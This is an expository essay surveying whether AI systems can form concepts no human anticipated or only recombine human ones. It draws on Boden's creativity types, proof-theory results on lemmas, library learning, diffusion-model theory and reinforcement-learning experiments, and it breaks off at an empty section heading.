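# Can AI systems produce concepts no human anticipated, or only recombine human ones?

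## What counts as a concept nobody anticipated

AI systems now prove theorems, play chess and Go better than any person, and propose hypotheses that laboratories then test. Some people think the systems do this only by searching and combining human concepts faster and more widely than anyone could. Others think some systems have formed concepts of their own. A concept here means a reusable way of grouping cases that changes what its holder can predict, prove or do, such as "prime number" in mathematics or "pinned piece" in chess. Recombination means making something new only by joining or varying elements already held. The question matters to scientists, who would like new concepts, and to the people who supervise AI systems, who may be unable to check a concept they do not share.

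The dispute is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing (1950) answered two versions of this objection to thinking machines. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow from what they were taught. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had rushed his calculations of what they would do. He thought this version rested on an assumption common among mathematicians and philosophers,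 that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, nobody would learn anything by working out consequences.

Turing went further in a later radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He granted that a machine does only what its programmers order, but said they need not know what their orders will lead to, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. If the program then did something interesting that they had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

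This is a fair answer to Lovelace, but surprise is a weak test because it depends on how carefully somebody looked beforehand. In his 1950 paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from its earlier ones. Nobody could have foreseen the output, but there is no reason to think it contained a new concept. A more relevant passage in the same paper suggested that most minds give back less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few are "supercritical" and turn a single idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

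### Combining, exploring, transforming

Most of the later debate uses the vocabulary of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and divided it into three types by the kind of surprise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking with its own rules. Players exhausted the space of noughts and crosses long ago but will never exhaust that of chess. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can have thoughts that the old rules made impossible.

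Boden's favourite example, in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), is benzene. In her account, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring, and this opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

Non-Euclidean geometry is a cleaner case, because its rules are explicit. Euclid's parallel postulate amounts to the rule that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. Together with the other axioms, it implies that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. Proving new theorems from these axioms is exploration, and it can never produce a triangle whose angles add up to 200 degrees. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) describe the change that makes such triangles possible. Replacing "exactly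 one parallel" with "none" gives elliptic geometry, while replacing it with "at least two" gives hyperbolic geometry, where the angles add up to less than 180 degrees. Junaid Mubeen illustrates elliptic geometry with a globe. Two lines of longitude both cross the equator at right angles, so they start out parallel, yet they meet at the North Pole. The triangle they form with the equator has two right angles, which already add up to 180 degrees, so the angle at the pole brings the total above 180. If the two lines start a quarter of the way round the globe from each other, the total is 270 degrees.

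Schapiro and colleagues also propose a measure of how deep such a change goes. They represent a field as a graph in which each rule points to whatever it presupposes, and they score a rule by how many others depend on it. The highest score always belongs to an axiom, because any other rule presupposes something that scores at least one higher: the rule itself depends on it, and so does everything that depends on the rule. The score varies with how the rules are written down, and it measures how much a change would disrupt but doesn't explain how anyone comes to make it.

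Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a given change is fundamental or a tweak.

Boden also distinguishes between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history, and this distinction matters more for machines. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl has still done something creative, and a psychologist studying how people come up with ideas can learn as much from her as from him.

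### Elements and operations

Anyone who claims that a machine only recombines human ideas needs to specify the elements it starts from and the operations it may perform on them. Otherwise the claim cannot be false. If the elements are the 26 letters and the space, and the only operation is to write one after another, then every English sentence that anyone will ever write is a recombination, including the first accurate statement of a law of physics that is still unknown. There are more than 10^143 strings of a hundred such characters, so knowing that a sentence is one of them tells us almost nothing about where it came from. Terry Dartnall (2005), in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, makes the point with *Hamlet*, which is a structure of words, though this doesn't explain why it is original or why it moves people.

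With narrower lists the claim has content, and the verdict can depend on what the lists include. Hyperbolic geometry cannot be derived from Euclid's axioms by deduction alone, since its central axiom contradicts one of Euclid's. If replacing an axiom with its denial is also allowed, hyperbolic geometry takes only one more step. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy more or less proposes this addition in *The Types of Creativity*, where he describes a "meta rule" for transformations: drop some constraints and see what emerges. So one historian may call non-Euclidean geometry a transformation and another a recombination, even though they agree on every fact of the case. The recombination description tends to leave out the choice of what to change, which du Sautoy takes to be the creative act. Euclid made several assumptions, and most ways of changing them produce nothing useful. Even elliptic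 geometry requires changing some of the other axioms along with the parallel postulate.

People who claim a transformation must provide the same lists. Boden demands that they identify the generative principles under which the idea was impossible, and Dartnall, who quotes her, doubts that they always can. The curve of a cheekbone is a property of the cheekbone and does not exist separately from it, so someone drawing a face does not assemble it from stored curves. If that is right, some human work has no list of elements. The same worry applies to neural networks, whose internal quantities vary continuously and are not divided into parts.

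The claim that AI only recombines existing ideas can also be made about people, and philosophers made it about people first. David Hume argued in 1748 that the mind's creative power amounts to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience supply. We imagine a golden mountain, for example, by joining the ideas of gold and a mountain. Hume at least specified the elements and operations, and he challenged opponents to produce an idea they could not account for. He then produced one himself. A man who has seen every shade of blue except one, and is shown the others in order, will notice the gap, and Hume thought he could supply the missing shade from imagination. Hume considered this exception too singular to justify changing his general principle.

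A modern version comes from the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, who cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions. Every one of them broke down into a combination, and Simonton extends the verdict to cases that Boden would call transformational, such as special relativity. Two hundred out of two hundred is suspicious. With no failures or routine work for comparison, it looks like a description that nothing could fail to meet. Simonton's own measure of creativity in fact gets its discriminating power from elsewhere:

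c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is how likely the scientist was to think of the combination straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how far the scientist knew that in advance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. A textbook solution is just as much a combination, but it scores 0 because it comes to mind at once and everyone knows it will work.

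Some of today's AI sceptics do specify the starting material and the operations. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) grant that agents built on language models combine and explore, but deny that they transform. The agents start with a statistical model of human language and sample from it. They can interpolate between the examples they have seen, as Hume's man does with his blues, and extrapolate beyond them, but they cannot invent new premises to explain what they observe (the argument from abduction). When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, Franceschelli and Musolesi classed that as extrapolation. They would count a novel non-Euclidean geometry as transformation, though they admit that nobody has a systematic test for transformation and that perhaps nobody can have one. *Creativity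 in Machine Learning*, a white paper from Cambridge's van der Schaar Lab, similarly concludes that the systems explore a defined problem deeply but struggle to revise the problem itself.

Franceschelli and Musolesi allow one exception, for models that later training has pushed away from the human pattern. Its scope depends on how developers build the models.

### How the systems get their concepts

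In 2009, Boden judged combinational creativity the hardest kind for a computer. Joining ideas at random is easy, but joining them aptly takes an adult's whole store of knowledge, which no program then had. A large language model starts with pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a body of text close to the whole of the web, adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit what people wrote. This gives the model something like an adult's store of knowledge, which is one reason the argument has moved on to transformation.

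In reinforcement learning, a network makes many attempts at a task, and developers adjust it towards whatever scored well. Human taste still shapes the outcome if human raters give the score, but if the score comes from checking whether the answer is correct, the network can earn it with a method no person ever showed it. Self-play, in which a program plays a game against itself and learns from the wins and losses, can remove human examples altogether. The best-known surprise from a program trained partly in this way is move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In pure self-play, the only elements left are the rules of the game, the design of the network and the learning procedure, so it is much harder to maintain that the program only recombines human ideas.

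A neural network can represent a concept that has no name. As the network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many familiar concepts correspond to directions in this space, called concept vectors. The further a point lies along a concept vector, the more strongly the concept is present. A direction that matches no human word may be an unanticipated concept, meaning one that was absent from the human record when the system formed it. It may also be noise or a blend of several ordinary concepts.

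A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks whether a formally written proof is correct by testing every step against fixed logical rules. If the proof passes, the theorem as formally stated follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether the proof contains a new idea.

### Four tests

Evidence on the question comes from board games, biology, pure mathematics and the insides of networks, and results so different need a common standard. Four questions will serve:

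1. Was the concept absent from the human record when the system formed it?
2. Does it do work that existing concepts did not do?
3. Does it carry over to cases other than the ones it came from?
4. Can people learn it, and do they perform better once they have?

Absence from the record is usually the hardest to establish. In *Creative Priming*, a study of how to get more original answers out of language models, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) call historical novelty nearly impossible to validate except on a narrow set of problems, such as open conjectures in mathematics, where the solution is unknown beforehand and people can verify it afterwards. They instead measure novelty to the model, and say the two kinds of novelty are converging as models train on more of what people have written. This convergence helps less than it might seem to, because an idea can appear in the training text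 under another name or in another field's notation, where a search for the obvious wording will miss it.

These answers can give different results for the same concept. Suppose a program starts from Euclid's axioms alone and arrives, today, at hyperbolic geometry. The concept is useful, applies to other problems, and can be taught, as students learn it every year. But it has been in print since the nineteenth century, so the program, like Boden's twelve-year-old, has produced an idea that is new to it but not to history.

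Suppose instead that the program singles out all triangles whose area in square centimetres begins with the digits 7319. Very likely nobody has described this group before, but it doesn't make any theorem easier to prove.

Suppose a program with access to no geometry book later than Euclid's discovers that, on a sphere of radius R, the angles of a triangle of area A add up to 180 degrees plus A/R² radians. The rule is useful and holds for every triangle on every sphere. It fails on an egg, which curves more sharply at one end than at the other and so requires the broader concept of curvature that varies from point to point. Generalization is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who reports that a machine's concept generalizes should give the range of cases.

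Last, suppose the program correctly predicts angle sums on surfaces of every shape using a quantity with a million terms, which no geometer can grasp or connect to anything else. If nothing like it was in the record, it is a useful, general concept that nobody anticipated, even though people cannot learn it. Another machine might learn it and improve. Geometers could check the program's predictions one at a time against measured triangles, but they could not tell in advance which ones would be wrong.

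## Theoretical arguments about recombination and its limits

Mathematicians build most of their new terms out of old ones, so if recombination could never yield a new concept, mathematics would contain very few. Logicians have an exact account of what an explicit definition adds. Start with a language L and add a defined term to get a larger language L⁺. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions that the traditional theory imposes on the definition:

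- Eliminability: for every formula of L⁺ there is a formula of L that is provably equivalent to it in L⁺.
- Conservativeness: every formula of L that has a proof in L⁺ also has a proof in L.

For example, if G means "greater than 3 and less than 10", anyone can rewrite a statement about G as one about 3 and 10. People can prove the same things about numbers with or without the definition.

This makes definitions look like shorthand. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell called the definitions in their *Principia Mathematica* "typographical conveniences". But they also wrote that a definition of something like cardinal number may "express a notable advance", a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*. The two remarks are easier to reconcile when we consider the length of proofs.

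### Lemmas and the length of proofs

A lemma is an intermediate result that a mathematician proves once and then uses as often as needed. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas, like defined terms, can be eliminated in standard logic. Roughly, one can replace each use of a lemma with the lemma's own proof.

The logicians Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov later showed how much copying this can take. They constructed sequences of theorems whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials in the length of the proofs with lemmas. A tower of three 2s, 2^(2^2), is 16, a tower of four is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. In his 1984 paper *Don't eliminate cut*, the philosopher George Boolos gave an inference whose proof fits on a few pages with a handful of lemmas but is too long to write down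 in the physical universe without them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) retells Boolos's argument.

Definitions alone do not shorten proofs this much. Avigad (2001), in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, proved that in any classical first-order theory with at least two objects, removing the definitions lengthens a proof only polynomially, which is far less than a tower of exponentials. A definition helps mainly through the lemmas that people state with it. For example, "prime number" takes a few words to define, and it is useful to number theorists because they can prove theorems about primes once and then cite them.

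Defining a concept entirely from earlier ones makes no new theorems provable in principle, because such definitions are conservative. But the concept can still determine whether a proof is short enough for anyone to write down. Breaking a machine's concept down into familiar parts therefore does not show that the concept is worthless, or even minor.

AI systems do not necessarily find such lemmas. Aryal compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs with mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people wrote. Most lemmas inside mathlib's proofs are used only once, so they organize the proof without shortening it, but a few proofs would be 2^300 to 2^450 times larger without their lemmas. In OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs are longer with their lemmas than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Aryal also estimated how much each proof could shrink if its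 writer proved every repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of that reduction, and mathlib's achieve 73%. Among proofs that call no automated procedures, the figures are 55% and 86%.

Mathlib is a demanding comparison because its reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them. Human research projects written in Lean are as long as OpenAI's and leave as many assumptions unused, but they state only about half as many intermediate claims per hundred steps. This is some evidence that the AI systems are worse at choosing what to reuse. But it concerns steps inside proofs, and a system that handles those poorly could still produce a good definition.

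### Coining concepts by compression

A program can use the same arithmetic to coin concepts. In library learning, a program searches its past solutions for a recurring fragment, names it, and adds it to its primitives (the basic operations it can use). DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, alternated between writing small programs to solve tasks and compressing those programs into a library. It combined simpler operations into a function that finds the nth largest element of a list, then used that function to sort lists. Its successors improved parts of this cycle. Stitch (2023) made the search for fragments much faster, and LILO (2024) used a language model to write the programs and give the new functions readable names. Cut introduction, a technique in proof theory, similarly compresses a finished proof by adding lemmas.

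For example, suppose a system has 16 primitives, so each symbol in a program takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Its solutions total 100 symbols, or 400 bits. A nine-symbol fragment that finds the largest number in a list appears six times in these solutions. Naming the fragment removes 54 symbols and adds 16: nine to write it out once, one to introduce the name and six to use it. That leaves 62 symbols. There are now 17 primitives, so each symbol takes log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, and the whole description takes about 253 bits instead of 400.

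In general, naming a fragment of length p that occurs u times saves

(u − 1) × p − (u + 1)

symbols, which is the sum Aryal uses to decide whether a lemma earns its place in a proof. A four-symbol fragment that occurs twice saves one symbol by this formula. But the system should still reject it, because the extra primitive makes every other symbol slightly more expensive and the total rises to about 405 bits.

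The effect on later searches is much larger. Suppose the next task needs a 20-symbol program that contains the nine-symbol fragment twice. There are 16^20 strings of that length, or about 10^24. With the new primitive, the same program is four symbols long, which leaves 17^4 = 83,521 strings to try.

In this example, with 16 elements and one operation, "largest number in a list" is clearly a recombination. It is also a concept, because the system can now solve tasks it could not solve before. The procedure depends on repetition in past solutions and on primitives that can express the concept, not on people already having the concept, although in this case they did. Some additions to a language fail the eliminability condition. For example, if someone points at an insect and names it Charlie, the old language may have had no description that picks out that insect. A new axiom can fail the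 conservativeness condition, because it may make it possible to prove things that could not be proved from the old axioms.

### Whether language models can form new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models fail at producing new axioms. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. If the rule is that rain wets the street, deduction goes from the rule and the case (it rained) to the result (the street is wet). Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. Abduction goes from the rule and a surprising result to a case that would explain it, or to an entirely new rule. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but says they have no mechanism for abduction.

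His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He argues that induction could not have produced it, because the data gave no reason to look for a new theory. When Einstein began in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it needs axioms. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein held by 1915. It might even have caught the mistake that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann abandon a nearly correct equation for two years.

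The remaining step is the equivalence principle, the idea that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable. Einstein reached it by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see released objects fall to the floor together. Zahavy argues that this required a simulation grounded in bodily experience. He calls language models structurally incapable of making this jump because they have only the words. He proposes connecting them to world models, networks that simulate an environment and let a system act in it, for example by cutting an elevator's cable.

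The argument from missing data works against only some kinds of compression. Newton's theory treats inertial mass (how strongly a body resists being pushed) and gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it) as separate quantities. Experiments had shown them to be equal to about one part in a billion, but the theory didn't explain why. A shorter theory would merge them, so Newton's theory could be compressed even though it had hardly any error. Zahavy replies that a compressor would add a planet before it adopted curved space, because curvature makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. This is a good objection to a program that accepts only immediate savings, as in the example above, but a much weaker one to a program that can search several steps ahead.

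The claim about bodily experience is weaker, because Einstein's account of how he reached general relativity does not show that there was no other way to reach it. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report two replies along these lines. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same field equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. Feynman, however, had hindsight and quantum field theory, which Einstein lacked in 1915. Farmer suggests that some abductions, perhaps including the equivalence principle, only require noticing that two independently developed structures are the same, which a diagram can reveal.

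Balani and Panda also cite Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete units. They say he was responding to a classical prediction of infinite energy, but historians more often describe him as trying to justify a formula that fitted new measurements. In both accounts, Planck worked with equations rather than imagined sensations.

Experiments show that models are weak at abductive reasoning. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models such as GPT and Llama generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, 2025), which Zahavy cites, describes models that seem to learn task-specific rules of thumb instead of the underlying law. Neither result identifies anything in the architecture that rules out abduction. A more direct test of Zahavy's claim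 would be to train a model only on text from before general relativity and see what it proposes.

### Search within a fixed type

Zahavy limits his proposal about world models to the physical sciences and leaves open what would play the part of experience in mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, starts from that gap and denies that mathematical invention is a single ability. He describes four modes, with no claim that the list is complete:

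| Mode | Where the new concept comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Making an existing practice into a mathematical object | Turing's 1936 machine, modelled on a clerk following a rulebook |
| Analogical | Importing a structure from the sciences | Entropy, which Kolmogorov and Sinai took from physics to classify abstract dynamical systems |
| Problem-driven | Solving a particular problem | Galois's use of groups to explain which equations have solutions in radicals |
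| Bridging | Connecting distant fields | A theorem linking the algebra of knots to their geometry |

Gangloff argues that strength in one mode probably does not carry over to the others. He is most optimistic about analogy, provided world models improve.

Within the problem-driven mode, Gangloff separates problems whose solution is a single object, such as a counterexample or a larger set with some property, from those that require a new kind of object. Programs like FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to propose candidates and then score them automatically, have done well on the first kind, where the type of object is specified in advance. Galois's question did not specify the type of object it required, and a longer list of solvable and unsolvable equations would not have answered it. Gangloff concludes that systems which recombine known moves within a fixed type can never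 reach such concepts, however long they run. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar distinction, judging a technique partly by how hard it would be to find by accident.

Gangloff acknowledges that he has inferred, not proved, his premise that current systems only recombine. His evidence is that nearly all the headline results of autonomous AI mathematics are single objects, and that one study found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics. Yet people designed FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to look for objects that a computer can score, so their record reflects that choice more than what a language model could do. Gangloff says he would be proved wrong if a system proposed a new category of object that later turned out to be fruitful.

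Even if the premise is true, the argument faces a further difficulty. A system that writes Lean can write definitions, and the type "definition in Lean" includes groups. A modern textbook defines a group explicitly, as a set with an operation that obeys a few rules, so the eliminability condition applies to it. Gangloff's main example of something recombination cannot reach is therefore, logically, a combination of existing terms. A search through all definitions would eventually find it, though that might take longer than the age of the universe. The question is then how efficiently a system searches, whereas Gangloff insists that it is what a system can reach at all.

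His suggested test for a genuine concept has a similar problem. He expects a new concept to be short and to make previously unprovable results provable, but by the conservativeness condition, no explicit definition can do the latter. The test makes good sense if "provable" means provable by someone with limited time and paper, and it then matches the results on proof length.

Unlike explicit definitions, new axioms can fail the conservativeness condition, so they are a better candidate for something recombination cannot reach. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), a survey of the replies to Zahavy, reports Saldaña-Ulloa's conjecture that withdrawing an axiom is the one step of discovery that cannot be reduced to others. But a programmer can easily add du Sautoy's "meta rule" to a program's list of operations, and then only the choice of axiom is left to explain.

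### Formal results on generative models

Neither Zahavy nor Gangloff derives a limit from the mathematics of how a model works. For a simple kind of image generator, Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, come close to doing so. A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, its developers gradually blur images into random static, and the network learns the score, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. To create a picture, the model starts from static and follows the score. With a finite set of training images x₁, x₂ and so on, the perfect score for a noisy image x has an exact formula:

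score(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × (√α · xᵢ − x) / (1 − α)

Here α falls from 1 to 0 as the noise grows, and wᵢ(x) is the probability that x began as training image xᵢ. Each training image pulls on x in proportion to that probability. As x moves closer to one image, that image's pull gets stronger, until x lands exactly on it. A model that learned its task perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training data, and any original images a model makes come from its errors in learning that task.

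Kamb and Ganguli trace the shortfall to two features of convolutional networks. Each pixel depends only on its neighbourhood (locality), and the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears (equivariance). They derive the best score possible under these constraints. This score draws each small patch of the picture towards some patch of a training image, independently of distant patches. The result is a mosaic in which every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

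Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. In a finished picture, every pixel must have the majority colour of the window around it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because each window contains at least six pixels of its centre's colour. A lone black dot on a white background breaks it. The model has seen only two images, but the number of permitted pictures grows exponentially with image size.

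The theory predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same static and compared the resulting pictures, using four sets of small images. They set the formula's window sizes to match those they measured in the networks. For the best-fitting versions, the median r² was roughly 0.9 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which arise because each part of the picture is generated without information about distant parts.

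No other claim of recombination in this debate is as exact about its elements and operations. But the fit drops to about 0.77 for a network with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence each other, and language models rely on attention throughout. Producing a new mosaic also doesn't require a new concept. The striped image contains a pattern that was absent from the training set, but the theory doesn't imply that the network has acquired a concept of stripes that it could use elsewhere.

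Language models also produce syntactic structures that are absent from their training text. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had such a structure. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether next-token prediction makes some kinds of novelty harder to learn. They built four small tasks in which they could check originality exactly. Two stand in for combinational creativity and require the model to find siblings or triangles in a network of connections it has memorized. The other two stand in for exploratory creativity and require it to construct scrambled lists of links that can be rearranged into a circle or a line. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, distinct and absent from the training data. If 80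 different outputs out of 1,000 meet all three conditions, the model scores 0.08.

In the sibling task, the model has to name two children and then their parent. This resembles writing a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the writer needs the punchline before the set-up. The sensible method is to pick the parent first and then two of its children. A next-token learner doesn't learn this method, because during training it sees both children before it has to predict the parent and can look up the parent they share. Instead, it has to learn which children go together. With 100 parents of 20 children each, the sensible method requires learning about 100 × 20 = 2,000 parent-child links, while the next-token method requires learning about 100 × 20² = 40,000 pairs of children.

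The experiments supported this analysis. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens at once, so that it could not use the shortcut, its score on the sibling and triangle tasks rose nearly fivefold. Next-token models usually failed by repeating their training examples.

This result is about inefficient use of data, and the gap should shrink as the training set grows. It also covers only new examples of a pattern the model has already seen, and Nagarajan and colleagues explicitly exclude transformational creativity. They did not test reinforcement learning or visible reasoning, in which a model could write down the parent before naming the children. They doubt that listing candidates one by one would work when there are very many, and in the triangle, circle and line tasks, no part of the answer naturally comes first.

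## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Nagarajan and colleagues could tell whether an output was original because they had generated all the training data themselves. Outsiders cannot check this for commercial language models, because developers train them on trillions of words that they rarely publish. An idea that looks new may come from an obscure thesis in the training data.

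Removing the names from a problem does not solve this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI could tell which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the evidence. Three of the five pairs came from the history of science, including relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, and the other two were invented. With the original names in place, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. With every name replaced, it scored 48%, about the same as guessing. It still got relativity right all twelve times, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory, but it was right in only 17 of 48 trials on the other four pairs. So a model that seems to rediscover relativity without the names may only have recognized it from its equations.

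*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events, especially when those events are only indirectly connected to the question. A clean test therefore requires controlling the training itself. Researchers can compare a model before and after one stage of training, train a model on artificial data, or train one only on old text.

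### What reinforcement learning adds

Franceschelli and Musolesi made an exception for models that later training has pushed away from the human pattern. The main candidate for such training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's answers, for example by comparing its answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions. Comparing the trained model with the base model, which is the model before this stage, shows what the stage contributed.

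The comparison depends on how many attempts each model gets. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1, the usual measure, has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving the second problem at least once, so its pass@256 is almost 100%, while the trained model's is 50%.

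Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when k was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

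A model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the visible reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school word problems. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such questions it had answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability. They concluded that the training makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

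The reason lies partly in the arithmetic of the training. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although these are the problems for which it most needs a new idea.

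Reinforcement learning may still be able to take a model beyond its base. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each of which the base model takes once in a thousand attempts. It takes both about once in a million, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. But if training on easier problems rewarded each step separately, it could raise the odds of each to one in two, and the model would then solve the hard problem about a quarter of the time. In practice it would have gained an ability, even though the base model could already take both steps. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing random tokens would also find every solution eventually, and their claim is about what a model can reach in a realistic number of attempts.

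Some later experiments look like examples of this. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL*, also from 2025, that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some of the puzzles on every attempt, while the base model never solved them. The largest gains came where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model did no better than the base model when both had many attempts, or did worse, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings.

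*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, studies how models learn to combine skills. The researchers made up functions that alter strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no model could have been trained on them before. If f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, then f(g(ab)) is bbaa. The model first learned each function separately. After reinforcement learning on problems that nest one function inside another, it could solve problems with deeper nesting than any in its training. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor imitating correct solutions to nested problems had this effect.

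This is recombination in the strict sense, since the model combines functions by applying one to the output of another. But it had learned this operation in a form it could reuse, which it could not do before. The result is therefore closer to a concept than Yue and colleagues' conclusion would suggest, although every programmer already has that concept.

Cai and colleagues selected twenty problems that a model could barely solve, or could not solve, in 256 attempts. They gave the model worked solutions from a teacher, then resumed reinforcement learning, and ran three rounds of this procedure. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. They describe this as moving the boundary of what a model can reason about. But the new patterns came from the teacher, and reinforcement learning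 only made them reliable. Yue and colleagues had made a similar point about distillation.

None of these experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, and leading companies now train much larger ones for much longer. The zero-advantage problem can occur at any size, but it arises less often in larger models, because a stronger base model fails every attempt on fewer problems.

### Generalizing in Boden's three ways

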